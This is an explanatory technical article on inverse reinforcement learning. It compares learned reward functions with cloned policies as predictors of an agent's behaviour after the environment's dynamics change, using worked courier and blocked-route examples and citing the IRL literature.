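# Learned rewards and learned policies as predictors of behaviour in a changed environment

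## Environments, policies, rewards and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical statement of what it is pursuing, from its observed behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program. An observer who only wants to copy the agent can take the simpler option of learning its policy, which is what it does in each situation. The choice matters most when the environment changes, because the observer then has no record of the agent acting under the new conditions. A long-standing argument favours learning the reward in that case, on the ground that a policy, unlike a reward, depends on how the environment works.

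### The Markov decision process

The usual model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics, or transition law, are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

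A courier at a depot has one parcel to deliver and can take either the road or the drawbridge. Taking the road gives a reward of −3 and always leads to the customer's door. Trying the drawbridge gives a reward of −1 and leads to the door with probability 0.8. If the bridge is up, the courier returns to the depot and chooses again. The reward at the door is 10, and the episode ends there. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

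A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward, and its Q-function Q(s, a) is the same total for an agent that first takes action a and follows the policy after that. For the best possible policy, the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

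In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states s′ with their probabilities P, assuming the agent acts optimally from there. The equation has exactly one solution. For the courier, the road has value −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6. The bridge has value −1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), where V is the value of being at the depot. If the bridge is the better choice, V equals the value of the bridge, and solving gives 7.56. Since this is more than 6, the optimal policy is always to try the bridge, a result that depends on the probability 0.8 as well as the rewards.

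Some authors also let the reward depend on the next state. Within one environment this adds nothing, since one can replace such a reward with its average over next states. But the average depends on the transition probabilities, so *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that the two rewards are equivalent only under those probabilities. If a bridge is open 80% of the time, a bonus of 10 for crossing it averages to a reward of 8 for trying to cross, which is too high once the bridge opens less often.

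### The soft-optimal policy

An optimal courier never takes the road. Real agents are less consistent, and much of the theory of IRL therefore works with a softer kind of optimum, in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choice of actions. The measure of randomness is Shannon entropy, and a weight λ, the temperature, sets how much it counts. The best policy under this objective makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/λ):

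$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}$$

The Q in this formula is a "soft" Q-function, which includes future entropy bonuses as well as future rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) gives the corresponding Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over next actions in the ordinary Bellman equation with a smooth function, λ log Σ exp(Q/λ), which approaches the maximum as λ goes to zero.

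At temperature 1 the soft-optimal courier tries the bridge 83.2 percent of the time. At temperature 5 the figure falls to about 60 percent, and at 0.25 it is 99.8. (A close relative, the Boltzmann-rational policy, puts the ordinary Q* into the same formula, so that the agent randomises now but plans as if it never would again. For the courier at temperature 1 it gives 82.6 percent, a small difference here, though the two are separate assumptions about an agent.)

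Theorists like the soft-optimal policy because it is unique and changes gradually as rewards change. Suppose the cost of trying the bridge rises from 1. The optimal policy always takes the bridge while the cost is below 2.28 and always takes the road once it is above. At 2.28 the two routes tie, and every mixture of them is optimal. An observer of an optimal agent would therefore see no change until the cost reached 2.28, and then a complete switch. The soft-optimal courier, at temperature 1, shifts gradually, choosing the bridge 53 percent of the time at a cost of 2.28 and half the time at about 2.40. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) sets out the general facts behind this. With a penalty such as negative entropy, the Bellman equation still has a single solution, the best policy is the unique maximiser of a strongly concave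 objective, and that policy changes by at most a constant multiple of any change in the Q-values.

The entropy bonus also lets an observer treat an agent's slips as random mistakes, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under strict optimality, a single slip would contradict the model. And because a soft-optimal agent takes every action sometimes, a long enough record shows what each action does in each state, provided the agent can get from any state to any other. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use this to justify starting their analysis from full knowledge of both the policy and the dynamics. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes soft optimality and extends the theory from finite tables of states and actions to much more general spaces,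 though none of this shows that any particular agent is soft-optimal.

### Learning with and without a model

The courier's Q-values above came from planning, which uses known dynamics to solve the Bellman equation without interacting with the environment. A model-free learning algorithm does not need to know the dynamics. It finds a good policy by trial and error, using only samples from the environment and a reward signal. After each step it has a state, an action, a reward and a next state to learn from.

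Q-learning, the textbook case, keeps a running estimate of Q for every state and action and nudges it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here α is a step size. Suppose the courier's estimates are 7 for the bridge and 6 for the road, the door is correctly valued at 10, and α is 0.1. The courier tries the bridge, finds it up, and returns to the depot with a reward of −1. The best estimate at the depot is 7, so this attempt gives a value of −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, and the estimate for the bridge drops to 6.83. If the bridge had been down, the attempt would have given a value of 8 and the estimate would have risen to 7.1. The procedure never uses the probability 0.8 directly; it affects the estimates only through how often each outcome occurs. Convergence requires that the learner keep trying every action in every state and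 that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, conditions that Sinha and colleagues describe as standard.

The difference matters to anyone using a recovered reward in a new environment, because they must still derive a policy from it. This requires either a model of the new environment, for planning, or access to that environment or a simulator of it, for trial and error. Someone forecasting how couriers will respond to next year's bridge timetable cannot yet try out routes under it, so they must plan.

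### Copying the behaviour or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly from a list of observed state-action pairs. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) describes it as supervised learning of a map from states to control inputs. With few states, the method can be simple counting. If the courier chose the bridge on 832 of 1,000 occasions at the depot, the cloned policy chooses it there with probability 0.832. With many states, a neural network or another fitted function replaces the counts. The method assumes that the agent's choices follow a stable rule that depends on the state the observer has recorded, but it assumes nothing about what the agent wants.

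IRL infers a reward function from the same pairs, but it also needs the dynamics of the training environment, where the observer watched the agent. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes the classical set-up, in which the observer knows the transition probabilities in advance; other methods estimate them or work from samples. IRL also needs an assumption about how the agent's policy arises from its reward, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms assume that the agent is optimal, Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal.

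The courier example shows why inferring a reward requires both a behavioural model and the dynamics. If the courier is soft-optimal at temperature 1, the gap between the soft Q-values of the bridge and the road is the logarithm of 832/168, which is 1.60. Without the behavioural model, we could not infer anything about Q from the frequencies. A Q-value combines an action's immediate reward with the value of what follows, so recovering a reward from the gap also requires the dynamics. Even with both, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

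Gleave and Toyer describe maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart introduced, as the most popular formulation. In its basic form, the reward is a weighted sum of features of states and actions, such as tolls paid and parcels delivered. The algorithm starts with initial weights and computes the soft-optimal policy for them. It then compares each feature's discounted total under that policy with the total in the demonstrations. If the total is higher in the demonstrations, it raises the feature's weight, and if the total is lower, it reduces the weight. The algorithm repeats these steps until the totals match, which yields both a reward and a policy.

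Inverse reinforcement learning depends on a model of how people behave, and the standard models are crude. They assume that people discount the future exponentially, though people appear to do so hyperbolically, and they leave out ways in which many people are averse to risk. Skalse and Abate expect some mismatch of this kind in nearly every application. Behavioural cloning avoids this risk because it copies behaviour without explaining it.

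### From control theory to machine learning

The inverse question is older than reinforcement learning. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, took an optimal policy and the constraints of a control problem as given and, in some simple cases, solved for the criterion that the policy optimises. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance criteria under which a given control law is optimal. He considered only linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic costs. For these systems, he derived a test on the system's response at every frequency that determines whether a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost.

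Engineers soon asked the same question about people. In a NASA report, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) assumed that a human operator steering a machine is optimising something and tried to compute what. They applied Kalman's framework to published mathematical models of human operators. Some of the models fitted the theory badly, and the results were inconclusive, though a few trends were consistent with an optimising operator. Economists took up related problems in the 1970s, inferring utility functions from choices.

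Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, one purpose was to model human and animal behaviour computationally, since its rewards are hard to specify by hand. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. It characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and, because that set is large, proposed choosing a reward from it that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse policies. Two of the paper's three algorithms require the whole policy, while the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories.

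### Performance and prediction

Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL both to acquire a skill from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. A method can succeed at one without succeeding at the other. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. That is enough for someone who wants a helicopter flown well, but Cao and colleagues want a reward that lets an observer predict what the agents will do in other settings.

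The two aims require different measurements. Arora and Doshi describe one measure that compares the value of the learned policy with that of the agent's policy under the true reward, and another that counts how often the two policies choose the same action. A learned policy can choose differently from the agent without losing value if the agent was indifferent between two actions. It can also match the agent nearly everywhere and still fail badly at the task because of one wrong action in a critical state.

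A change of environment can widen the gap between the best action under an agent's reward and what the agent actually does. Suppose the drawbridge starts opening only 30 percent of the time, and the observer has recovered the courier's reward exactly. Planning with that reward in the new environment correctly selects the road, which is worth 6, over the bridge, which is worth 4.59 to anyone who keeps trying it. But if the courier goes on using the bridge out of habit, a forecast based on this plan will be wrong every morning, while a clone of the old policy would have predicted the courier's choice correctly.

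## The argument that a reward stays valid when the environment changes

When the drawbridge becomes less reliable, the courier's old policy can become wrong even though the courier still wants the same things. The Bellman equation represents the reward separately from the dynamics, so an observer who knows the reward can apparently keep it, replace the dynamics and solve for a new policy.

Arora and Doshi credit this argument to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, and there is no straightforward way to revise it directly. The same change does not affect the reward. Two years later, Ng and Russell called the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Lecture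 slides from McGill University (2024) list the idea as a presupposition of apprenticeship learning, which seems accurate.

The phrase is about tasks, though, and defining what a learner should achieve is different from predicting what a particular agent will do. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do claim that a transferable representation of an expert's behaviour makes it possible to predict how the expert would act in unseen circumstances. They contrast a cloned policy, which is tied to its training dynamics, with a reward, which can "in principle" transfer.

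### The four premises

As a claim about what an observed agent will do, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent acts near-optimally for some reward.
2. That reward does not change when the dynamics change.
3. Observation in the training environment recovers the reward well enough.
4. A fresh learner, trained on the recovered reward in the new environment, finds what the agent would do there.

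"Well enough" in premise 3 means that the recovered reward has to lead to the same behaviour as the true one in the new environment, but need not match it exactly. Even this can fail, because rewards that fit the same observations may lead to different behaviour once the dynamics change.

Premise 4 claims both that the learner finds a good policy for the reward and that the agent would arrive at the same policy. The first claim is enough for an engineer who wants a robot to take over the courier's round, but predicting what the courier will do requires both. The second claim is false if the courier keeps to the old route out of habit.

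Researchers often build most of these premises into the statement of the problem. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert has an unknown reward and follows the soft-optimal policy for it under whichever dynamics the observer selects. This means that the expert is optimal, the reward stays fixed and the expert re-optimises after every change, so they only have to prove that the observer can recover the reward. (An appendix relaxes the optimality assumption, which adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.) *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also explicitly describes IRL as assuming that a reward exists which would induce the desired behaviour if one planned with it in the new environment. That is the behaviour an engineer wants, which may differ from what the expert would do.

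Villin and colleagues score a recovered reward by how much value, under the expert's true reward, is lost by someone who acts on the recovered one. Under their assumptions, this score also measures how well the recovered reward predicts the expert's behaviour. Because their values include the entropy bonus, the loss equals the temperature times the total Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the learner's action probabilities and the soft-optimal ones, summed over the states the learner visits. A small loss therefore means that the two sets of probabilities nearly agree in those states. But the soft-optimal probabilities are the expert's own only if the expert re-optimises when the environment changes. If the expert does not, a recovered reward can have a perfect score and still predict the expert's behaviour badly.

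### From observation to forecast

Someone who accepts the premises can forecast as follows.

1. Observe the agent in the training environment and record its states and actions.
2. Infer a reward from the record, using the training dynamics and a behavioural model.
3. Insert this reward in the new environment, so that every transition there earns whatever the recovered function assigns to it.
4. Train a model-free learner in the new environment until its policy settles.
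5. Read off the learner's action probabilities in each state. These are the forecast.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this procedure as far as step 4 on simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on a reward hidden from the IRL algorithm, learned a reward from the expert's demonstrations, and then optimised the learned reward in a test environment with significantly different dynamics. They call a policy "a less portable representation for transfer". Their aim was good performance under the hidden reward. They did not have an expert re-adapt to the test environment, so they could not compare its choices with those of the policy trained on the learned reward.

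The learner in step 4 needs no model of the new dynamics, since it works from sampled next states, and the observer computes its rewards from the recovered function. To get those samples, the learner must act in the new environment or in a simulator of it, and its early decisions will be poor. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote a warning that such decisions do no harm in a simulator but can have serious consequences when people are part of the environment. They also note that Q-learning is often too slow and noisy to be useful with real-world experience alone. Most successful recent applications therefore train in simulation. Rawat and Rust count these as model-based in one sense, because the simulator runs on a model of the dynamics even when the learning algorithm never uses that model directly. In practice, then, the forecaster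 usually still needs a model of the new dynamics. For a small problem with known dynamics, planning gives the same answer faster.

The learner must also optimise the same objective that the behavioural model assumes for the agent. Ordinary Q-learning looks for the single best action in each state. If the observer assumed the agent was soft-optimal when inferring the reward, the learner has to maximise reward plus entropy at the same temperature, or its action probabilities will be wrong even with a perfect reward.

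### A blocked route

The argument is strongest in a very small example. An agent can go left or right to reach a goal. The left route takes 2 steps and the right route takes 4, with no further choices on the way. Each step gives a reward of −2, and reaching the goal adds 20. The agent is soft-optimal at temperature 1 and does not discount future rewards.

The left route is worth 20 − 4 = 16 and the right route 20 − 8 = 12. The probability of going left is

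$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{16}}{e^{16}+e^{12}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982$$

An observer who watches long enough can clone this policy accurately without knowing anything about steps or goals.

Now a barrier closes the left route at its entrance. Going left takes one step and returns the agent to the start. The clone still assigns a probability of 98.2 percent to going left, because it maps states to action probabilities and the starting state has not changed.

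The true reward gives a different forecast. Write V for the soft value of being at the start. Going right is still worth 12. Going left is worth −2 + V, since the agent pays for a step and then faces the same choice again. Under the soft-optimal policy the probability of an action is exp(Q − V) at temperature 1, so

$$\pi(\text{left}) = e^{(-2+V)-V} = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$$

The forecast is 13.5 percent left and 86.5 percent right. The goal's payoff and the length of the right route cancel out, and only the cost of a wasted step remains. (Solving for V gives 12.15, which puts the value of going left at 10.15. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which ignores its own future randomness, would go left 11.9 percent of the time.)

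A model-free learner reaches these numbers without being told about the barrier. Suppose both of its estimates start at zero and it goes left first. It receives a reward of −2 and returns to the start, whose soft value is then log 2, or 0.69. The sampled value of going left is −2 + 0.69 = −1.31, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate moves from 0 to −0.13. After enough trials, with step sizes that shrink suitably, the estimates settle at 10.15 for left and 12 for right.

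The gap between the forecasts also matters for performance. An agent following the cloned policy in the new environment would walk into the barrier about 55 times on average before going right, at a total cost of 109. An agent following the soft-optimal policy would walk into it 0.16 times on average.

The example, however, assumes that the observer knows the true reward and that the agent will re-optimise after the barrier goes up. It also depends on setting the penalty for hitting the barrier at 2, the same as for any other step.

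### How the reward is written

In a Markov decision process, any reward can go with any transition law on the same states and actions. The second premise is the stronger claim that a reward which describes an agent's aims in the training environment still describes them in the new one. Whether that is true depends partly on what the reward is a function of. Arora and Doshi list three common forms: a reward for being in a state, R(s); for taking an action in a state, R(s, a); and for a whole transition, R(s, a, s′), which includes the next state.

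Many theoretical papers, including that of Cao and colleagues, use the second form. Converting a reward on transitions to this form requires averaging it over next states under the old dynamics, so the resulting reward still depends on those dynamics when it is used in the new environment.

In the two-route example, a reward written on states and actions can fail badly when the environment changes. The reward is −2 for setting off left from the start and 18 for stepping on from the halfway point, which is the goal's 20 minus 2 for the step. This describes the agent perfectly in the training environment. Suppose the barrier now stands beyond the halfway point instead of at the entrance, so that the second step returns the agent to the start. The old reward table still gives 18 for that step, so each lap from the start to the barrier and back earns 16, and a learner that does not discount will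 walk laps forever. The agent that the table was meant to describe gets −4 from a lap, and goes left with probability e^−4, or 1.8 percent.

The obvious reply is to define the reward on outcomes, giving −2 for each step and 20 for arriving at the goal. The barrier then causes no trouble, since nobody arrives. This makes the second premise much safer, but the argument now relies more on the third. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much more. Behaviour in one environment depends only on the average reward of each action over its possible next states. An observer can therefore raise the reward for one next state and lower it for another, keep the average fixed, and fit the data exactly as well. The paper calls this S′-redistribution.

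The bonus of 10 for crossing the courier's bridge averages 8 per attempt in training. A bonus of 5 for crossing and 20 for finding the bridge up also averages 8, so an observer cannot tell the two apart however long they watch the courier in training. If the chance of crossing falls to 30 percent, the true bonus averages 3 and the alternative averages 15.5. For any number L, a bonus of 11.2 − 0.4L for crossing and 1.6L − 4.8 for finding the bridge up averages 8 in training and L in the new environment.

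Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics, and any function of state and action, there is a reward that is indistinguishable from the true one in the training environment but whose average over next states in the new environment equals that function wherever the dynamics differ. So if the reward can depend on the next state in any way, the training data don't constrain its average in the new environment for those states and actions. Skalse and colleagues also note that this particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action.

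Each form of reward has its own weakness, and the blocked route shows both. When the barrier stands at the entrance, a reward on states and actions gives the right forecast without any further assumption, because setting off left costs 2 wherever it leads. A reward on outcomes needs a number for the transition from the start back to the start, which never happened in training. The agent goes left 0.7 percent of the time if that transition costs 5 because hitting the barrier is painful, and 36.8 percent of the time if it costs 1 because turning round is quick. The forecast of 13.5 percent comes from the observer's assumption that all steps cost the same, which is sensible but cannot be checked against data from the training environment.

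### Changed bodies, prices and places

A reward that penalizes actions can also be hard to carry over to a different body or machine, because the same action may warrant a larger or smaller penalty there. *Learning Action Translator for Meta Reinforcement Learning on Sparse-Reward Tasks* (2022) uses a locomotion reward with one term for the speed of the torso, which depends only on the current and next states, and another, controlled by a coefficient c, that depends on the action. If c is zero, the whole reward is a function of outcomes, and it makes sense to use it for a body that moves differently. Using it when c is above zero assumes that a given command warrants the same penalty in both bodies.

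In the two-route example, the agent might acquire a machine that cuts the effort of a step from 2 to 0.5. With the left route blocked at the entrance, it would then go left 60.7 percent of the time, because idle attempts now take less effort. An observer who still assumed an effort of 2 would forecast 13.5 percent. The observer could have avoided this error by writing the reward on effort instead of on steps, since the agent's dislike of effort never changed. But they would then have to measure effort, which a record of states and actions may not contain. They would also have to know how the new machine converts steps into effort, which is now part of the dynamics.

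The same argument applies to prices. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little to show how people would respond to a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute how the car market would settle under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Economists call the reason for using preferences here, instead of a summary of past purchases, the Lucas critique. The forecast needs separate preferences over cars and money, because a single number for the appeal of buying a new car, fitted to purchases under the high tax, would already include the effect of that tax.

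The new environment may also contain states that the old one lacked. Arora and Doshi expect that the learned reward will then only need extending, whereas an observer would have to discard a learned policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an observer can calculate a new state's reward after measuring its features.

How well this works depends on whether the relevant features varied during training. Suppose the left route is still blocked and a third route opens, which reaches the goal in 3 steps but crosses a stream. If only steps count, the new route has a value of 14, and the forecast is that the agent takes it 76 percent of the time. If the agent dislikes wet feet enough to subtract 5 for the stream, the value is 9 and the forecast falls to 4 percent. Neither of the old routes crossed water, so the observations contain no information about the weight on water. An algorithm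 that leaves this weight at zero is guessing, and a forecaster who forgot to list water as a feature has made the same guess without noticing. According to Skalse and colleagues, if the states that can be reached in the two environments are very different, there are no guarantees, and the learned reward will mostly reflect the algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to prefer some answers to others.

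Route choice on real roads combines several of these problems. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of the field, describes learning a reward as especially attractive when part of it, such as a preference for safe roads, can plausibly stay fixed while destinations and networks change. That part can then be used to plan routes on the new map. But a reward fitted to trips in one city may also reflect that city's congestion, the opportunities it offers, the kind of people who use the platform that collected the data, or sensor faults. The review recommends testing for invariance across environments before relying on it. For a forecaster with data from only one city, the second premise is still an assumption.

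## What a policy carries into a new environment

How useful a learned policy remains after the dynamics change depends on the change and on what the observer learned. Part of the case for learning rewards is that the policy stops being useful, as the courier's did when the bridge began opening only 30 percent of the time instead of 80. But if the figure falls only to 50 percent, an optimal courier still takes the bridge every time, and a clone predicts every trip correctly.

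### Five learned objects

Besides a policy or a reward, an observer might learn the agent's Q-function or a model of the dynamics. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) stresses that such a model needs to reproduce only the properties of the environment that matter for its purpose. A fifth object the observer might learn is the successor representation, which Dayan (1993) introduced in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For a given policy and starting state, it lists the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits discounted.

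A courier who always tries the bridge can expect 1.22 discounted visits to the depot, including the current one, and 0.88 to the door. The reward is −1 for each visit to the depot and 10 for the door, so the value of being at the depot is −1.22 + 8.78 = 7.56, as the Bellman equation gave.

| Learned object | After a change of dynamics alone | After a change of reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Right only where the agent's choices stay the same | Right only where the agent's choices stay the same |
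| Q-function | Wrong wherever the change affects later rewards | Wrong wherever the change affects present or later rewards |
| Successor representation | Wrong wherever the old policy leads to the change | Gives the old policy's new value at once |
| Dynamics model | Needs correcting only at the changed transitions | Carries over whole |
| Reward | Carries over, if it is written in a suitable form | Needs replacing |

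Neither a reward nor a dynamics model gives a forecast without the other.

The Q-function fails because the transition probabilities P are part of the Bellman equation that defines it. The successor representation M of a policy π obeys a similar equation:

$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbf{1}[s=s'] + \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)\, M^\pi(s'',s')$$

The first term counts the present visit if s is the state in question, and the rest adds the discounted visits expected from the next state. The equation contains P but no reward. If the penalty for trying the bridge rises from 1 to 3, the old visit counts immediately give a new value of −3.66 + 8.78 = 5.12. This is less than the road's value of 6, so the courier should switch. If instead the bridge starts opening only 30 percent of the time, the true counts become 2.70 and 0.73 and the value falls to 4.59, but the old counts still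 give 7.56.

In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) speed up IRL with a feature-based version of the successor representation, and so assume that all the tasks share the same dynamics. Even with shared dynamics, a change of reward can cause problems, because the successor representation counts expected future visits to each state under the old policy. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), an agent using these counts may fail to adapt when the new reward is somewhere the old policy rarely went.

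The Q-function is more useful than it appears in the table, because an observer who has also kept the old dynamics can recover the reward from it and plan again. By the Bellman equation, the reward is the Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows. For the bridge this gives 7.56 − 0.9 × (8 + 0.2 × 7.56) = −1, which is the correct reward.

### Why a local change has distant effects

Blocking a passage changes one entry in a dynamics model. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that it can also change the value of every state from which the agent would have used that passage. An agent that has stored only values or visit counts has to correct the entry for each of these states separately.

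*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) simulates grid-world versions of the psychologist Edward Tolman's maze experiments. In the latent learning task, an agent first explored a maze at random. The experimenters then repeatedly placed it at a location with a reward, without letting it walk there. An agent using the successor representation found the shortest path as soon as it was returned to the start, but an agent using stored state values and one step of lookahead did not.

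In the detour task the agent first learned the shortest path to a reward, and then a barrier closed that path. The agent met the barrier only from the neighbouring square, so it corrected the visit counts for that square and left the counts for the start as they were. Back at the start, it headed for the barrier. The agent with stored values failed as well, while one that planned with a full dynamics model took the detour. Russek and colleagues varied the parameters widely and found no settings under which a failing algorithm passed. (*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* mentions a simple task in which people, too, adapt less readily to changed transitions than to changed rewards.)

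An agent that stores values or visit counts therefore behaves, on its first trip back, like the courier who keeps using the bridge out of habit. A clone predicts that trip correctly, but a forecast from the agent's true reward does not.

### Changes that leave the ranking intact

An optimal policy depends only on which action is best in each state, so the Q-values can change a lot without affecting it. For the courier, the bridge remains the better choice as long as it opens more than 44.4 percent of the time. At 50 percent, the old policy of always trying the bridge is still optimal, even though it is now worth 6.36 and the old Q-function still gives 7.56.

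A soft-optimal courier is harder to predict because its choices also depend on the size of the gap between Q-values. At temperature 1, its probability of taking the bridge falls from 83.2 to 66.7 percent when the bridge opens only half the time. The clone still picks the more likely route but gets the frequency wrong.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example of how much performance and prediction can differ. Five squares lie in a row. Leftward and rightward moves each have their own probability of success, and a failed move leaves the agent where it is. The agent has to reach either end and then return to the centre on the next move. Moving left from the left end returns it to the centre, as does moving right from the right end. Always moving left therefore has the same probability of success as a single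 leftward move, and it is optimal as long as leftward moves are at least as reliable as rightward ones.

Suppose leftward moves work 90 percent of the time and rightward moves 60 percent, and the policy is to always move left. If these rates fall to 50 and 30 percent, the policy remains optimal, although it now fails half the time. If instead rightward moves improve to 95 percent, always moving left still achieves about 95 percent of the best possible success rate. But an optimal agent now heads for the right end, so the old policy predicts the wrong destination every time.

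### One policy for many environments

Training a policy in a single environment does not select for good performance in any other. Domain randomisation addresses this by training one policy in many simulated environments, with properties such as friction or mass drawn at random for each. The policy still maps states to actions, but it is trained to do well on average across the range. Robust reinforcement learning instead maximises the worst result in the range.

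The policy with the highest average value can differ from the one that does best on the worst kind of day. Suppose the bridge opens 80 percent of the time on half of all days and 30 percent on the others, and the courier cannot tell which kind of day it is. Always taking the road is worth 6. Always trying the bridge is worth 6.08 on average, and the best fixed mixture, which tries the bridge about 70 percent of the time, is worth 6.19 on average. On bad days, however, any use of the bridge brings the value below 6, so always taking the road is best for a courier who wants to do as well as possible on those days.

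Both methods need a reward to train on. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents RIME, which trains a policy without one by imitating several experts, each trained under different dynamics. RIME runs a single policy in all the sampled environments and trains classifiers to tell its state-action pairs from each expert's. It then adjusts the policy to make the pairs harder to tell apart, giving priority at each point to the expert the policy resembles least.

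Chae and colleagues trained policies with RIME on simulated robots at 50, 100 and 150 percent of their normal mass, then tested them at 5 percent steps across that range. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, RIME's policy had an average return of 3,597, against 411 for a behavioural clone fitted to demonstrations from the same experts. On Ant, which has four legs, RIME's policy averaged 4,506 and the clone 4,057. How well a cloned policy transfers can therefore depend on the robot, since under the same relative changes in mass the clone failed almost completely on Hopper but had a return only about 10 percent below RIME's on Ant.

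These returns measure performance. Two experts may act differently in the same state because one is heavier, and a single map from states to actions cannot match both. On Ant with varied gravity, RIME's policy scored higher in the middle of the range than policies trained by single-environment imitation did at their best. That result is useful for building a robot, but it isn't evidence that the policy predicts what an expert would do at an intermediate gravity.

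### Unfamiliar states and changed effects

Some failures of cloned policies come from missing data. Chae and colleagues cloned each expert and used the clones to teach a shared policy. Learning failed because the shared policy reached states the experts had never visited, where the clones produced inappropriate actions. Demonstrations from those states would have helped.

Even a million observed choices at the courier's depot would not help if the bridge now works differently. The recorded frequencies are precise, but they describe what the courier chose before the change, when the same action in the same state had a different effect.

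Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) come close to isolating this second problem in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*. They studied a method that learns an approximate successor representation for many policies at once, so that a user can specify a reward later and get a policy without further training. The data came from random movement through grids with varying walls and doors, and covered nearly every combination of position and action. But a door reachable from a given square in one layout was a wall in another. The method averaged over the different outcomes across layouts and produced a policy that was suboptimal in every layout, including those in the training data. In two maze environments, it did no better than acting at random.

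One change can cause both problems. If the city permanently closes the bridge and sends couriers round by the harbour, actions at the familiar depot have new consequences, and the harbour itself is new. To find out which problem a clone has, a researcher can start it in rarely visited states under the old dynamics, or change only the transitions between familiar states. A recovered reward helps when the effects of actions change, but it may be as uninformative about the harbour as it was about the route across the stream.

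### Policies that take history as input

The courier who cannot tell good days from bad ones gets some evidence from the first attempt. If the bridge is up, there is about a 78 percent chance that the day is bad. A courier who tries the bridge once and then takes the road gets 6.38 on average, more than any fixed mixture can achieve. A courier who knew the kind of day in advance would get 6.78.

The courier is at the depot both times but does different things, so no fixed map from states to actions can describe this behaviour. A policy that takes the history of the episode as input can describe it. This policy stays the same when the environment changes, but its input differs, which can make the policy appear to change. An observer who had recorded the courier's location and earlier attempts each morning could clone this policy and would correctly forecast that the courier uses the road more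 on bad days.

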